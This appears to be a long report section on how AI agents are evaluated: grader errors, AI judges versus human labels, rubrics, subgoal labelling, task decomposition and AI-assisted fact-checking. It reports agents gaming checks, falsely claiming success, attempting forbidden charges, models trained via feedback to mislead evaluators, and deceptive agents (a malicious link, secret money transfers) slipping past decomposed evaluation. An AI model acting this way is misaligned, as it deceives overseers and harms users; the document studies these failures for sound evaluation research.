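Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how many recorded passes were wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran the grading code on the saved work of five models and found errors among both the recorded passes and the recorded failures. For each model, two to nine passes changed to failures, and one or two failures changed to passes.

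A check can also be too easy to satisfy. While building tests for scientific software, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its own checks. Most rejected correct work, but two let incorrect work through. Because of one of these two, a 134-line program could get full marks on a fluid-flow simulation task without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the task description and set one of the error measures to zero.

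Agents can also pass by luck. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) studied customer-service runs in which an AI model played the customer. This model sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry out the action. Some runs passed by accident as a result.

An agent may also try something forbidden and fail. In one run in *PolicyGuard* (2026), an agent tried to charge a $192 fare difference to a gift card after claiming that the card held $200. The airline's system rejected the charge because the balance was too low. Nothing in the database changed, so the run got full marks, but the same behavior could do damage in a system with weaker checks.

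Cao and colleagues counted a success as corrupt if the agent had broken or misstated a policy, invented data, claimed an action it hadn't taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. By this standard, between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 succeeded more often than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% to 61%), but less often once corrupt successes no longer counted (16% to 27%).

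The AI judge that found these faults, GPT-5, was also one of the three models under test. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. They didn't do the same for the successes the judge had cleared, so it may have missed some faults. The definition is also strict, since a misstated rule counts as much as an unauthorised refund. Someone deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds would want separate counts of the two.

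Agents can also cause harm outside the deliverable, such as the deleted files in APEX-Agents. A final-state check catches such harm only if it covers the affected part of the state. Checking only the new spreadsheet would miss a deleted budget, and comparing the whole folder might still miss information that the agent emailed to the wrong person.

### One set of runs, four verdicts

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared several ways of judging the same work. Two models attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, for a total of 2,160 runs, and Im scored each run in four ways:

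- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with an answer key.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls.
- The same judge did this again with the company's policy document in front of it.
- A simple rule asked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had occurred.

When the judge evaluated a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs. In nearly all of the disagreements, the judge passed a run that the benchmark failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

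To find out who was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any of the scores, then settled their disagreements. They found 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation against policy, and 55 with nothing wrong. Every judge in the table below saw the full conversations. In the main experiment, where long conversations were cut, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 runs with forbidden changes.

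| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The rule's perfect score is unsurprising, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the task called for no change and the agent had made one, which is exactly what the rule tests. A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the database. The benchmark's scoring caught 40 of these, the rule 24, and GPT-4.1 mini between 6 and 9. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent should have made a change but changed the wrong thing or did so at the wrong time. To use the rule, someone must also specify beforehand whether each request should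 lead to a change, but this is much less work than writing out the correct final database.

As in Ye and colleagues' experiment, seeing the steps was not enough. The judge could see the cancellation and still approved it. An evaluator also has to know what should have happened, and a smooth conversation can make a wrong action look right. When given the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also marked most of the good runs as failures.

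The two people also found the steps harder to judge. They agreed on 84% of runs about whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but on only 65% about whether it had followed the policy. They then decided to ignore missteps that the agent had corrected and ask only whether the final state complied, which made the policy question more like a question about the outcome. This raised agreement to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31.

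Im also had a model check each database change before the agent could make it, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In two retail runs that Im traced, the checker rejected valid requests because it was given only a shortened record, which omitted the order's status in one run and the customer's login in the other.

Results and steps reveal different faults, so it makes sense to score them separately. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use websites. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site demands a login gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. An agent that buys the product but adds an unwanted warranty fails on outcome and loses some process marks. A single combined score would not show whether the agent or the website was at fault.

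### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the extreme case of judging by the result. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Its proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked on it. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, quotes OpenAI as saying that it took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it.

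Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Each line of a Lean proof has to follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a small program checks that it does. The agents probably produced a huge number of failed attempts and wrong ideas, but if the final proof passes, people can trust it without reading those attempts or knowing whether the agents were careless or overconfident.

People still have to read the statement that Lean checked, with its definitions, and decide whether it matches what they meant, but the statement is far shorter than the record of the 10,000 agents' work. OpenAI's result concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force, which the official prize problem allows. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved a stronger version with no outside force. If OpenAI's formal statement had left out the word "smooth", the agents could have chosen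 a force that becomes infinite, and the theorem would have been correct but uninteresting.

Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show where its ideas came from. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put drafts of related work into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work and says Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the model. Resolving that dispute would require records of the process.

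Most agent work involves no statement precise enough for a proof checker to verify. For example, whether a company can afford a second factory depends on forecasts and on how much risk the board will accept. An evaluator could use a program to check that the spreadsheet adds up and that debt stays below the limit in the loan contract, but someone would still have to read the contract to get the limit right.

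### What training learns from each kind of score

When developers use evaluations to train an agent, they also need to know which actions to encourage, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the agent in the factory task does 179 steps well but enters the loan as £25 million instead of £2.5 million at step 94, and the evaluator fails the run. If training uses only that verdict, it discourages the good steps along with the bad one.

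Training on final verdicts alone can still work, because a bad step appears more often in failed runs than in successful ones, but it takes many runs. If runs with a certain mistake pass 40% of the time and runs without it pass 60%, a researcher who had only the final verdicts would need nearly 100 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator who noticed the mistake could point it out after one run.

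Step scores provide that information, but scoring the 180 tool calls at one minute each would take three hours. The scores can also be wrong, since the annotators in LongRCA Bench blamed the same step in only 40% of pairs. An agent rewarded for every sensible-looking step may also learn to take more steps than the task needs. Scoring a few subgoals is a possible compromise.

Software could find some bad steps without an evaluator. Dong and colleagues classified 122 genuine failures by their main fault. In 36 of them, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. A program could flag such repetition, though the researchers haven't tested one, and it would have to allow for pages that are slow to load.

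#### Errors in the ratings

An agent trained on evaluators' verdicts also learns from their mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow the training down. If an evaluator gave the wrong verdict on a random 20% of runs, true success rates of 40% and 60% would appear as 44% and 56%, and a researcher would need nearly three times as many runs to detect the difference.

Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because more data doesn't remove them. For example, two agents might each succeed half the time, but one admits its failures and the other always claims success. If evaluators believe 40% of the false claims, the honest agent scores 50% and the other scores 70%. Training on these scores would favour the dishonest agent, and more reliably so with more ratings.

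It also matters whether a grader's errors are accepting bad work or rejecting good work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that only the first kind rewards failure, though it doesn't measure this. The paper does show that a single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a grader makes. On one benchmark, an AI grader wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria per round of grading than another with a similar overall score.

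In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge an answer. After the training, they were more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. Some of the incorrect programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The models were small and produced single answers, so the figures don't carry over to today's agents.

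Later studies have found that agents also make failed work sound successful. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), agents had to follow a long company handbook. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing sections it had violated. Advani reports similar false claims of success. Neither study traces the behaviour to human feedback, but evaluators who trust an agent's closing message would reward it.

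### A mathematical model of limited feedback

Wenjun Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, asks how much a model can learn from people whose feedback carries only so much information. In Cao's model, what a person wants first becomes a judgement in that person's mind, and the judgement then becomes feedback, such as a rating. Each stage can pass on a limited number of bits, and the smaller of the two limits is the capacity, C. Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want, and acting on the wrong one costs at least L. Cao proves that

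average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. With 1,024 possible aims, log₂ M is 10. If a mistake costs 1 and the feedback carries 3 bits, the average loss is at least 0.6. With 6 bits it is at least 0.3. A single pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit, which gives 0.8. Step scores could carry more, but only if the evaluator understood the steps well enough to have more to say.

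The inequality is a theorem, but it applies to real training only if its assumptions hold there. It assumes that the two stages have fixed limits and that feedback on one example is independent of feedback on the next. It also assumes that every action can be matched to one of the M aims and that any mismatch causes a loss of at least L, which Cao says researchers must verify for each task. The capacity is also unknown, and the paper doesn't measure how many bits an evaluator can convey about a long agent run.

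Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get past the limit. In the model, this is because the learner receives only one piece of feedback about each new aim, and labels about other aims don't reveal the new one. If five evaluators independently judged the same work, their combined feedback could carry more information, which would lower the limit. The result therefore supports collecting better feedback on each run, perhaps through more evaluators, more time or more detailed scores.

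A second theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, and this limit depends partly on the same capacity. The two limits apply to the same quantity only under further conditions, including that the training data come from the same artificial set of aims. Cao also suggests that once a model has learned all it can about what people want, further training fits the quirks of their feedback, which could explain why models flatter users or exploit flaws in the scoring. This is an interpretation of the mathematics, and Cao reports no experiment that tests it.

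## Does dividing an evaluation into parts help?

Dividing an evaluation replaces one hard judgement with many easier ones. An evaluator who can't tell whether 180 steps and three deliverables amount to good work can often tell whether one figure matches its source. Dividing the evaluation also gives developers more information than a single pass or fail, provided that someone can combine the answers correctly.

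Researchers divide evaluations in three main ways. A rubric divides the work by criterion, such as whether the totals agree or the recommendation is clear. Subgoals divide it by stage. For example, an evaluator of the factory task might check whether the agent found the loan contracts, then whether it built the forecast, then whether it wrote the memo. In recursive division, evaluators split a question into smaller ones, and split those again if they are still too hard. They then use the answers at each level to judge the level above, as Wu and colleagues did with summaries of books.

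### A rubric for the factory task

Suppose the agent recommends borrowing to build the factory and overlooks the limit in the loan contracts, but does everything else well. An evaluator might score it like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet calculates five years of cash with working formulas | 20 | 20 |
| The building cost matches the quotation in the folder | 15 | 15 |
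| Debt stays within the limit in the loan contracts | 15 | 0 |
| The forecast shows what happens if sales fall | 15 | 15 |
| Figures agree across the memo, slides and spreadsheet | 15 | 15 |
| The memo makes a clear recommendation | 10 | 10 |
| The slides are readable and in the company's style | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

This work gets a high score of 85, even though a board that followed its advice would break the company's loan contracts. If another agent respected the limit but left out the fall in sales and produced ugly slides, it would score 75. The rubric therefore ranks the dangerous work above the safer work.

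*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends testing for this fault by calculating the score of work that fails an essential requirement but meets all the others. Here that score is 85%. Giving the loan criterion more weight lowers it only slowly. To bring it down to 50%, the loan criterion would need a weight of 85, as much as the other six criteria together. Work that met only the loan criterion would then also score 50%.

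The usual remedy is to make some criteria mandatory. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses this formula:

score = G × (weight of criteria met / total weight)

G is 1 if the work meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. If the loan limit is mandatory, the first agent's score drops from 85 to 0 and the second's stays at 75. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models identify problems that nobody has pointed out, also gives zero for any mandatory failure. Work that passes every mandatory criterion starts at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.60 more for meeting the rest. The reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well its author explains it. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage projects, checks for fatal failures separately from the weighted score. It also gives some criteria negative weights, so certain faults reduce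 the score.

An evaluator's mistakes matter more on mandatory criteria, because wrongly failing a single one reduces the whole score to zero. If a rubric has ten mandatory criteria and the evaluator wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, independently, about 18% of perfect deliverables will score zero. It therefore makes sense to keep the mandatory list short and limit it to failures that evaluators can recognise reliably.

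### Do criteria lead to better judgements?

A good formula can't make up for criteria that people judge badly or that miss what matters. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with whole-document judgements on 30 legal tasks. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for each task. Practising lawyers scored documents against rubrics that other legal experts had written and also, without a rubric, chose the better of two documents.

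The lawyers' choices matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. When the researchers pooled the judgements for each task, the correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring with the rubric.

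This is a poor result for rubrics, but the test suited comparisons because it asked only which document was better, not whether either was fit to send to a client or what the developer should fix. The intended order also came from the prompts, so its accuracy depends on how well the researchers managed to produce worse work on purpose. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic.

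Splitting a judgement into parts can also reduce agreement between raters. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' written answers, human raters agreed more on overall performance than on individual criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for only 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics. Two raters may give an answer the same overall mark even though one blames a weak paragraph on its evidence and the other on its reasoning.

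Who writes the rubric also matters. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better of two responses in each of 100 cases. They were 92% accurate with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Two annotators are too few to give a precise figure, but the gap is large, and the same people judged the same cases with both kinds of rubric.

### Labelling every step in OSWorld-Pro

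Subgoals have an order, which rubric criteria usually lack. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used that order to label the runs of agents that operate a desktop computer. The NVIDIA team collected 67,264 labels on 305 tasks, which averaged 9.2 subgoals each. The average run had 55 steps.

An AI model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. Annotators then answered four questions about each step, in this order:

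1. Which subgoal was the agent working towards, if any?
2. Was that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Did the step make observable progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it for the first time?

The annotation guide gives the example of adding a closing slide to a presentation, changing its title and saving the file under a new name. When the agent clicks the New Slide button, its subgoal is to create the slide. The subgoal is feasible if the program allows new slides, and the step both advances and completes it if the slide appears. Checking afterwards that the slide is there usually doesn't count as progress. If a subgoal isn't feasible, the answers about progress and completion are automatically "no".

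An annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on a task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 person-hours, or roughly 18 minutes per step. At first, experienced reviewers only commented on the annotators' labels, but they found it hard to give thorough feedback that way. Wang and colleagues then had each reviewer label the whole run before seeing the annotator's answers. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps, the annotator had to redo the work.

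The table compares the annotators' labels with reviewers' blind labels and with those of an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question about the step | Human agreement (Cohen's kappa) | Human macro-F1 | AI judge macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress made | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

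Macro-F1 weights the yes and no answers equally, however rare one of them is. People marked about 15% of subgoals infeasible, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would be right about 85% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 46. GPT-5.6 Sol made a milder version of this mistake, marking only 5.1% infeasible. Feasibility is hard for people to judge too, because an agent that can't find a menu option may not have opened the right menu yet.

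The human agreement is far higher than in LongRCA Bench, where annotators picked the same root cause in only 40% of pairs. Judging whether a step advanced a particular subgoal is easier than identifying which of 156 steps ruined a run. But Wang and colleagues also made agreement easier by dropping tasks with unclear goals or subgoals that didn't depend on one another, and by normally letting a step target only the current subgoal or the next one. Much professional work is less orderly. An analyst may build half a forecast, discover a missing contract and start again.

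The labels record behavior that a check of the final state would miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. When a subgoal was impossible, the same model gave up after an average of 9.5 steps, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept trying for an average of 39.8.

Wang and colleagues scored new runs with the AI judge, which agreed with people on whether a subgoal was finished 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for human reviewers. Labelling all 305 tasks with the judge cost about $250. However, an agent's main score is the percentage of tasks on which it completed every feasible subgoal, and the judge's accuracy on whole tasks may differ from its accuracy on subgoals. Tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, so if the judge's errors were independent, it would label every subgoal correctly on only about 57% of tasks, and human reviewers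 would do so on about 66%. Some of those errors wouldn't change the task's result, since a task with one unfinished subgoal has already failed.

### LH-Bench: criteria from an expert's procedure

OSWorld-Pro's subgoals describe what the agent should achieve, while *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) also scores how the agent does the work. Four experienced engineers wrote a procedure for turning designs made in the program Figma into working websites. The agents received the procedure as instructions, and the engineers' scoring criteria followed the same stages.

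Four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, make up the process score:

- inspecting the design and exporting its images (weight 0.30)
- collecting colours, fonts and spacing in one shared file (0.25)
- dividing the page into reusable components (0.25)
- building, previewing and correcting the site (0.20)

The engineers tied scores to events that a judge could find in the transcript. On the last criterion, an agent gets a 3 if the site builds. For a 4, it must also open a preview and make at least one correction based on it. It is easier for a judge to check whether that happened than whether the agent "planned well".

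The separate scores show a developer strengths and weaknesses that the total hides. Google's Gemini CLI scored 2.95, 1.66, 3.28 and 3.45 on the four criteria, for a weighted total of about 2.8. It was the best of the three main agents at building and correcting the site but by far the worst at collecting the design's styles, where it scored 1.66.

Gupta and Chandwani had three AI judges score the same 92 runs twice, once with the experts' criteria and once with criteria written by an AI model. The judges agreed more when using the experts' criteria (a kappa of 0.60) than the AI-written ones (0.46). The experts' version also had fewer criteria (four instead of eight) and clearer boundaries between scores, so expertise may not explain the whole improvement.

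The AI judges agreed with one another much more than with the only human expert, who could have had unusual tastes. On individual runs, agreement between the AI judges and the expert was only 0.08 for the finished website and 0.06 for the process. The process figure may not mean much, because the expert was comparing finished websites, but that doesn't explain the low website figure. People and AI judges still agreed that two of the agents were better than Gemini CLI, so the scores may be good enough for a rough ranking but not for deciding whether a particular website is acceptable.

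As with any list of expected steps, these criteria can cost an agent marks for finding a better method.

### When every part has to be right

Suppose a verdict depends on 50 separate judgements, and each is 98% accurate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance, each judgement would have to be about 99.9% accurate.

The effect of a wrong judgement depends on how the evaluator combines the answers. In a rubric with 50 criteria, the evaluator makes one wrong judgement on average. If the criteria are equally weighted, that mistake changes the total by two percentage points, but if all 50 are mandatory, it can reverse the verdict.

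Checking each part more than once can help a great deal. If three people judge each part independently and the majority decides, accuracy on each part rises from 98% to about 99.9%, and the chance of judging all 50 parts correctly rises to 94%, though this takes three times as much work.

Errors are rarely independent, though. An evaluator who misunderstands the loan contract may get several criteria wrong for the same reason. Shared errors make it more likely that all 50 judgements are right, because the same number of mistakes falls on fewer evaluations. If average accuracy is still 98%, then in the extreme case, where the evaluator gets either everything right or everything wrong, all 50 are right 98% of the time. If one misunderstanding instead makes every judgement wrong in 1% of evaluations, and the remaining mistakes are independent, all 50 are right about 60% of the time.

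Shared errors are harmful when people count on one judgement to catch a mistake in another. If three evaluators each miss a serious error in 1 of 10 cases and work independently, they will all miss it in 1 of 1,000. If they all rely on the same mistaken summary of a contract, they will all miss it in 1 of 10.

### Judging one step at a time

Recursive division depends heavily on these calculations because each level relies on the one below it. One version is iterated amplification, a method of scalable oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones.

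Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested a small version with people. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. Another expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The system accepted the main claim only if every step seemed sound.

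Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With arguments two levels deep, averaging about four steps, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted one of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and other reasonable cut-offs gave accuracies between 55% and 67%, so the benefit was modest and uncertain.

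Some mistakes came from missing context. Quotations calling a film's activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that they were in high school, but the full review showed they were immature adults. The evidence was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression. Ought also examined nine false claims that the method accepted under a different cut-off. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that the argument lacked a key piece of evidence, which suggests that dividing up a document doesn't necessarily make omissions easier to spot.

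### When no part contains the question

In Ought's experiment, each argument at least began with the claim the judges had to assess, but dividing an evaluation can also leave out the original question entirely.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) divided questions into subtasks only when GPT-5-mini was unsure of its overall answer. The model split each of these questions into about nine subtasks on average, answered each subtask and reported its confidence. People recruited online handled the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

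| Type of question | People alone | With divided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up online | 45% | 55% |
| Long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Extremely hard specialist questions | 0% | 18.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8.3% |
| Does this assistant have a hidden aim? | 57% | 0% |
| Is this agent secretly sabotaging its task? | 17% | 0% |
| Is this assistant spreading a lie? | 100% | 0% |

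The best evidence for division comes from the factual questions. One type of question asked for a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. People could look up each fact separately, and the final accuracy was 55%, compared with 30% for the model on its own and 45% for people. For the stories, people received almost none of the subtasks and the result only equalled the model's own accuracy, so it is weak evidence about human evaluation.

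The comparison used only 122 questions, and the improvement on specialist questions came from two correct answers. People's 50% score in science may also be too high, because the correct option always appeared first. But dividing the evaluation led to a wrong answer on every deception question, and the researchers could see why.

In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and sent none to a person. No subtask in either case required anyone to judge whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

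Even perfect answers to those subtasks would not have revealed the deception. The 36% calculation assumes that 50 correct answers give a correct verdict, which is true only if the parts together cover the whole original question. An evaluator of the factory task could check every formula and quotation without asking whether the agent had left out documents that would change the recommendation.

Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of question it is dividing and requiring it to include the step that decides the answer. For deception, they propose showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages marked. They haven't tested these changes, and marked passages could lead evaluators to overlook the rest of the conversation.

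### Parts that experts dispute

Even a careful division may leave some parts that nobody knows how to judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), makes this argument about AI agents that do AI safety research. In the paper, the final product of such research is an estimate of how likely the next AI agent is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. People would use the estimate to decide whether to release that agent.

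The argument starts from the premise that no one can safely test a powerful agent by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. For example, they might train a smaller model to scheme and study how to detect it. Dividing the final estimate into parts would then raise questions such as how relevant that experiment is to the new agent. Experts disagree about such questions and may share the same mistaken assumptions, but existing methods of dividing work assume that a person can judge each part correctly. If people misjudge the experiment's relevance, every estimate that relies on it may be wrong, even if the experiment was faultless.

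Bowkis and colleagues add that combining the parts is difficult. They imagine ten papers that each suggest an agent isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If the other nine add nothing to the first, it is 33%. Someone could judge all ten papers correctly and still reach a dangerously confident conclusion by treating them as independent.

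Defenders of decomposition can reply that the parts don't have to be easy to judge, only easier than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but they consider it an open question whether the parts are easier in the research they have in mind. They probably are in much of the factory task, where checking a quotation is plainly easier than deciding whether to build.

Dividing an evaluation into parts can also show where evaluators disagree and whether the disagreement matters. They may disagree, for example, about whether a sensible worst case is a 10% or a 30% fall in sales. If the company can afford the factory either way, they don't have to settle the argument. If it can afford the factory only with the smaller fall, the board at least learns what its decision depends on. *KWBench* uses a related idea to choose its mandatory criteria. People who can't agree on the ideal answer may still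 agree that a particular failure would cause harm, though somebody has to think of that failure in advance.

Another possible reply is to judge the whole as well as the parts. An evaluator could see the answers to all the smaller questions and then decide whether the deliverable is acceptable, which would give them a chance to notice a missing question. This would save less time than judging only the parts, and the evaluator may simply trust the answers if they are all positive.

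For shared errors, Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers have proposed for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. If ten papers rely on the same assumption, a network can stop people from counting it ten times, but only if they know that the papers share it.

They also propose testing ways to divide an evaluation on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. For the factory task, a finance expert could read the whole folder and give the correct verdict, while non-experts judged only the parts. Such a test could show how much division helps people who know less than the expert, but it couldn't directly show whether division works when the experts are wrong too.

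## Does AI assistance make human evaluators more accurate?

AI assistance can make human evaluators more accurate, but it can also lead them to repeat the AI's mistakes. Researchers combine people and AI in two main ways. With assistance, an AI provides material such as evidence, a criticism or a suggested verdict, and the evaluator decides after considering it. With routing, a rule determines, case by case, whether to use a person's verdict or an AI judge's, without changing what the person thinks.

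In the factory task, an assistant might show the evaluator the clause that limits the company's debt. A router might use the AI judge's verdict on the spreadsheet's arithmetic and send the recommendation to a finance expert to evaluate.

### The most that routing can gain

Routing helps only if people and AI make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured this by comparing the majority answers of small groups of evaluators, working without AI help, with the answers of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet. Every question falls into one of four groups:

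| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The opportunity is the share of questions on which a person would correct the AI. The risk is the share on which a person's wrong answer would replace a correct one from the AI. A perfect router would always pick a correct answer if either source had one, so the three accuracies are:

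AI alone = both right + risk = 65.3%

people alone = both right + opportunity = 62.5%

perfect router = both right + opportunity + risk = 78.0%

Subtracting the first line from the third shows that a perfect router beats the AI by exactly the opportunity, and subtracting the second from the third shows that it beats people by exactly the risk. The router beats the more accurate source by less, so its gain over that source is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 12.7 points.

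A real router also makes mistakes. If it chose people for 40% of the opportunity questions and 30% of the risk questions, it would correct 5.1% of all answers and make 4.7% wrong, a net gain of less than half a percentage point.

The gain also depends on how much the errors overlap. If people and the AI had been just as accurate but had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on 13% of questions instead of 22%, and a perfect router would have reached 87%. Pairing an AI model with a second model helps less than pairing it with people. Claude Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's, and a perfect router between the two models would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people.

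### Checking facts one sentence at a time

Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence that routing and assistance can both work. They used 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers of late 2023 and early 2024, and three specially trained fact-checkers per sentence provided the gold labels. They also trained an AI fact-checker, which split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

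The AI judged each sentence about 50 times. Badly formatted outputs were discarded, and the most common verdict among the rest was used. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 31 of 50 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.62.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of people recruited online was right on 80.6%. A router accepted the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's vote otherwise. It sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. The people's vote was right on 71.3% of those and the AI on 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

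Fewer than half of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on low-confidence sentences. About 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold and the router did not use people's votes. Even if people had judged all 280 low-confidence sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

#### Evidence with and without a verdict

The team then tested nine kinds of assistance, each with a separate group of evaluators, and had another group work alone. The table compares three of these groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

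| What evaluators saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. The bottom row shows over-reliance, where evaluators trust the AI when it is wrong and do worse than they would have alone. Evaluators who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when the AI was right but lost about as much when it was wrong. Showing only the overall verdict and the AI's confidence also caused over-reliance. Evaluators who saw only the evidence improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong, perhaps because quoted evidence can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion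 from it.

Evaluators over-relied on the AI even though the display had warnings in several places that its output could be misleading. The over-reliance persisted in a separate test in which the researchers offered to double evaluators' pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct.

To combine evidence with routing, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from evaluators who saw the search results and quotations. Majority votes were now 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

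#### What practice changed

Some of that last improvement probably came from practice. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the 91.3% came from a round open to people who had taken part before. The team later repeated the unassisted test and three of the assisted tests with the more experienced group. Unassisted individuals improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Routing with unassisted people gave 90.3%, and adding evidence raised it only to 90.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

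The most complete display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, had become harmful. It lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

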